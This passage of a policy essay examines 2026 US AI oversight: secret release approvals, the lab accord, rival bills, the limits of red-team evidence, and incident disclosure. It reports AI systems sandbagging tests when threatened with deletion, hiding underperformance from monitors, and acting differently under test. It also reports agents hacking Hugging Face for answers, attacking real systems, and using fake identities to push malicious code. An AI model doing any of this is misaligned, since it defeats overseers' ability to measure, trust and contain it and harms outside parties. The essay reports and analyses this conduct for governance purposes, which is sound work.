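There is less evidence of a general system. Anthropic had already released Fable 5, after testing that included the US government, so Commerce recalled the model rather than blocking its launch. GPT-5.6 is the only clear case of a developer waiting for approval. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, but does not mention a hold on its release. No company has publicly tested what would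 happen if it refused.

In summer 2026, a developer with a model that was very good at hacking needed the government's consent in practice to release it. Unlike an ordinary licensing system, this arrangement had no criteria, deadline for decisions or appeal process that outsiders could see, which made it harder to challenge.

The framework might have supplied those features, but the White House was still keeping it secret in mid-October. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington on 4 August to review a draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country couldn't have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. Keeping the NSA's benchmarks secret makes sense, because publishing them would show attackers what the agency can detect and let developers train for the test, but there is less reason to withhold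 the criteria and deadlines.

### The September accord

The administration added another voluntary scheme in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems. Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", and six signed an accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

The accord had no dates until December. The companies then agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

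A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because the commitments, as published, set no deadline for the auditor to finish. They also don't require the auditor to attack a model, or the company to delay a launch after a bad finding. They do include a specific promise, which the 2023 pledges mostly lacked.

The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force named after Trump's preferred term for AI, is behind the deadlines. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. After the events of June, companies may take the warning seriously even without a law behind it.

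### What the bills in Congress would change

Congress could replace these arrangements with a statute. Anthropic and Conner both want one that lets the government block or restrict dangerous models under clear rules. The main proposals differ on who would test the models and who could stop their release.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, test advanced models. Developers couldn't deploy a model without taking part, and those that did would face fines of at least $1 million a day. However, the bill doesn't set a standard that a model must meet to be released. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks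 rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. It combined independent evaluation with a government power to suspend a model's development or deployment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill, it would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. That would have blocked other states from following California, New York and Illinois.

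Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. All three proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

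| Bill | Who tests | Who may block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) | The Energy Department | No one on the results alone, but a developer that doesn't take part can't deploy |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Independent verifiers | The government, which could suspend development or deployment |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |
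| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval every advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on testing. Its evaluators would examine a model before the company used it internally and before release, which would cover a model that escapes during development. The act would also set safety standards that models had to meet. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model without setting such standards, so developers might find the government's decisions nearly as hard to predict as those of summer 2026.

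### Capacity, delay and political control

All of these bills need a competent regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a proposed requirement for testing before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". This problem would affect the SAFE AI Act most, because its evaluators would have to work inside every covered company. CAISI has $10 million and has lacked a permanent leader for months. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later.

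A regulator that falls behind will let dangerous models through if models can launch unless the government objects, and will hold up safe ones if every model needs approval, as under the MONITOR Act. The Act would move the testing to private verifiers, but someone in government would still have to read their reports and decide whether to approve each model.

Developers object to delay because they can lose customers in even a few weeks. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises them to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their launch plans. Companies can tolerate a month's delay if they can plan for it. Fable 5's users lost access for 18 days without warning, and this kind of interruption is probably worse for business than a longer review with a fixed end. A delay can also be useful if hospitals and power companies get the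 model before criminals do, because they can find and repair some of their weaknesses first.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, developers could release models until mid-2028 without most of the new checks.

The objection about political control is the hardest to answer with more money. In November the Associated Press, relying on two unnamed former officials, reported that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The administration had by then renamed the centre CAISSI, for "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence". Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer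 to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

Clayton is also gaining authority. He already leads the intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force, and in November he was set to become interim head of the White House cyber office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director consults the head of that office before deciding which models are covered.

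A government that can block dangerous models can also use that power for political reasons. Conner notes that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court for months before Commerce acted, and that a secret process could give one party's campaign access to a new model before the other party's. Private verifiers would make it harder for an administration to invent a bad result, but all three December bills leave the final decision with the government. Conner proposes requiring the government to disclose any restriction, letting the developer challenge it in court and possibly letting Congress overturn it. A court could then ask for the evidence, which Anthropic said it had received only verbally in June.

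## What the results can show and who gets to see them

A single successful attack proves that a model has a flaw, but failed attacks don't prove that it is safe, because the next tester may think of a better one. This is awkward for a government that wants to base release decisions on red teaming. A test that finds no flaws is still some evidence of safety, but how much depends on who tested, for how long and with what access.

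### What 3,000 clean attempts prove

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 independent requests, picked at random from the kind it will receive in use, and it handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. In general, after n independent requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

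At 10 million such requests a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million attempts without a failure. A program could send that many requests, but someone would still have to check the grading.

Even this bound fails against attackers, because they don't choose their attempts at random. They look for weak points, learn from each refusal and reuse whatever works. If one wording in a million defeats the safeguards, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who knows it can succeed every time and share it.

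An average can hide the risk from repeated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks in one test of malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. If every attempt were independent, an attacker with 330 attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. For another set of tests, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, in which the attacker gets a number of attempts and the model passes only if it resists all of them.

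### How much effort an attack takes

The UK AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, using a publicly known flaw. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. By then the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

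A team with only six hours might have found no problems with the second system. The time needed also depends on the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies put it at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that reports only its biology results may be showing its strongest defences.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and estimated the cost in dollars. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak, and the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. A dollar estimate is more useful than "no jailbreak found" because readers can judge whom the cost would deter. For example, $14,000 might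 deter a teenager but not a government.

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in the UK AISI's tests. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the UK AISI's testers had inside access that ordinary attackers lack, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the flaws before FAR.AI tested the model.

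### Weak elicitation and models that recognise a test

A model can also get a clean result because testers failed to draw out its full abilities. Scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and divide up a task, makes a large difference to its performance. UK AISI reports that in late 2024 the best scaffolding raised average success on a standard programming benchmark by almost 40% over a basic set-up. The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

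Computing power also affects test results. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes a 2026 study in which raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power changed its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. If a model's score is still rising when the tester runs out of computing power, the final score is a poor guide to what an attacker with more computing power could get from the model.

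More effort in red teaming may not help if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026, which had input from more than 100 experts, found it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use. Some models can change their behaviour when they detect a test, according to the report's press release, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

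In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that developers would delete high-scoring models. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The researchers planted the note to elicit this behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary testing. The UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own past tests for models reasoning about underperforming and found none, though a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

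Searches like this depend on models writing down what they are doing, and that evidence is becoming less reliable. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without being detected by the company's monitors. It was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, but the tests behind that finding have the same weakness.

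### Changes after the test

Developers keep changing their products after testing ends. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the end of the month it had added two more models to the system card, along with "dots", which are always-on agents that run on Astra. Readers can see these changes because OpenAI keeps a dated log and describes the additions in appendices. But testing a model in conversations doesn't establish how it will behave as an always-on agent.

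The log also records corrections. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. It also added a caution to its alignment results: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Models with publicly available weights are harder to assess because anyone can alter them after release. The UK AISI found that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The developer can't repair copies already on other people's computers, so a test of the original safeguards is soon out of date.

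### Security theater and useful repairs

In early 2024, when governments were relying heavily on red teaming, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined recent industry exercises and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They found serious doubts about what the term meant and what role the practice could play in regulation. They argued that companies might well use red teaming effectively in private, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but provide little protection.

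*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the practice is too narrow because it focuses on technical flaws in models and neglects the broader critical thinking used in military and cybersecurity exercises. Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 products, acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The team imitates real attacks on the whole product, including the software around the model.

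Red teaming can fairly be called theater if readers of the report learn only that experts attacked the model. The criticism is less convincing when the developer fixes what the experts found. According to the UK AISI, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to seven hours after several companies had added layers of safeguards and worked harder to find and fix them.

OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's filters using universal jailbreaks from automated red teaming. It then trained Astra to resist attacks better. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, because OpenAI built at least some of its jailbreak tests from attacks designed to beat earlier models. Still, OpenAI used an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training for half the prompts in its fixed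 tests, which makes it less likely that Astra had memorised the attacks.

Testers also need to attack a model's safeguards again after the developer repairs them, because only a second round can show whether the repairs worked. In May 2025 the UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI describes this work as ongoing and not tied to one launch. A law that required only one round before release would miss much of the benefit.

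### The testing incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. The main one was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand its significance. The break-in at Hugging Face began around 10 July, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July.

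OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator had left the connection open. One model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, but the newest of the three models stopped.

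A government tester, the UK AISI, also had an accident. On 28 July it discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had been acting against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

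Rules that begin at release would not have prevented any of this. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned 18 months earlier that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research argues that the Act may apply once a company uses a system internally, but the earlier stages would still be exempt.

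Toner (2026), in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, proposes regularly running today's pre-release tests on a company's best internal models, perhaps every quarter. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI developers to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, where regulators oversee the work as well as the product. Regular testing would cover models like OpenAI's research model even if the company never released them.

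But all three incidents happened during tests. Testers often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a law that requires more of these tests could cause more accidents unless it also sets containment rules. The UK AISI is adding tighter internet controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. OpenAI now requires models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely.

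Some lawmakers want a way to intervene at any stage. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency powers.

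### What reaches the public

The public knows about these incidents because the organisations involved chose to disclose them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on reporting "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that these laws may not cover the Hugging Face case. Three of the four categories of incident in the laws require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to establish before an investigation.

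Ordinary test results reach different readers depending on the channel:

| Channel | Who sees it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The public | Whatever the developer omits, beyond any summary the law requires |
| EU model report | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | For the public, most of the evidence |
| Hiroshima Process report | The public | Detailed results for each model |
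| Government test results | The government and usually the developer, with some results published | Dangerous details, and often the names of the models |
| Tests of models that stay internal | Usually only the developer | For outsiders, nearly everything |

The Hiroshima Process began in 2023, when the G7 group of large democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting system for the code in February 2025. Companies answer standard questions about how they manage risk, including how they test, and the OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare companies' stated practices. But companies describe their general approach in their own words, so a reader may learn that a company uses red teams without learning how its latest model performed.

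An EU model report covers a particular model in detail, but under the Code of Practice, signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. Outsiders therefore have to trust the AI Office to notice a weak test.

Governments disclose only part of their testing. The UK AISI has published assessments of the hacking abilities of named models, including GPT-5.5 and, jointly with CAISI, Kimi K3. But its trends report doesn't name the system that testers broke in 10 minutes or the one that took them seven hours, so a hospital choosing between the two couldn't tell from the report which was harder to break. The US hasn't published its framework for reviewing models before release.

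### How much to publish

The best argument for secrecy is that a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it, and a detailed test of weapons knowledge may remain dangerous permanently. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, as with the NSA's benchmarks. Companies also have a fair claim to protect trade secrets, but that claim is much stronger for a description of how a filter works than for the number of hours testers spent attacking it.

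Public reporting can also put honest companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena point out that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. If a law requires companies to report whatever their risk assessments find but sets no minimum standard for the assessments, a company can protect itself by looking less carefully.

The summer's events are good evidence for publication. Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI had described its own, and the two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. A confidential report from OpenAI to a regulator might have led to the same review, but only if the regulator had passed on the warning. Publication also lets customers compare products, and FAR.AI's hundredfold spread suggests that products differ enough for the comparison to be useful.

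A government could require a public summary stating which version the testers attacked, how long they spent, what access they had, whether they succeeded and whether the developer fixed the flaw before launch. None of this would help an attacker much. The regulator could receive the full record, and the attack method could stay confidential until the developer had fixed the flaw, as is common in cybersecurity.

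Outside reviewers can also read material that isn't public. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the alignment failures behind the Hugging Face incident and published their own report. For less serious findings, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports, which would show patterns without identifying any one company. They also want regulators to share more information with each other. Some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, so a warning sent to a state office might never reach the federal officials best able to act on it.
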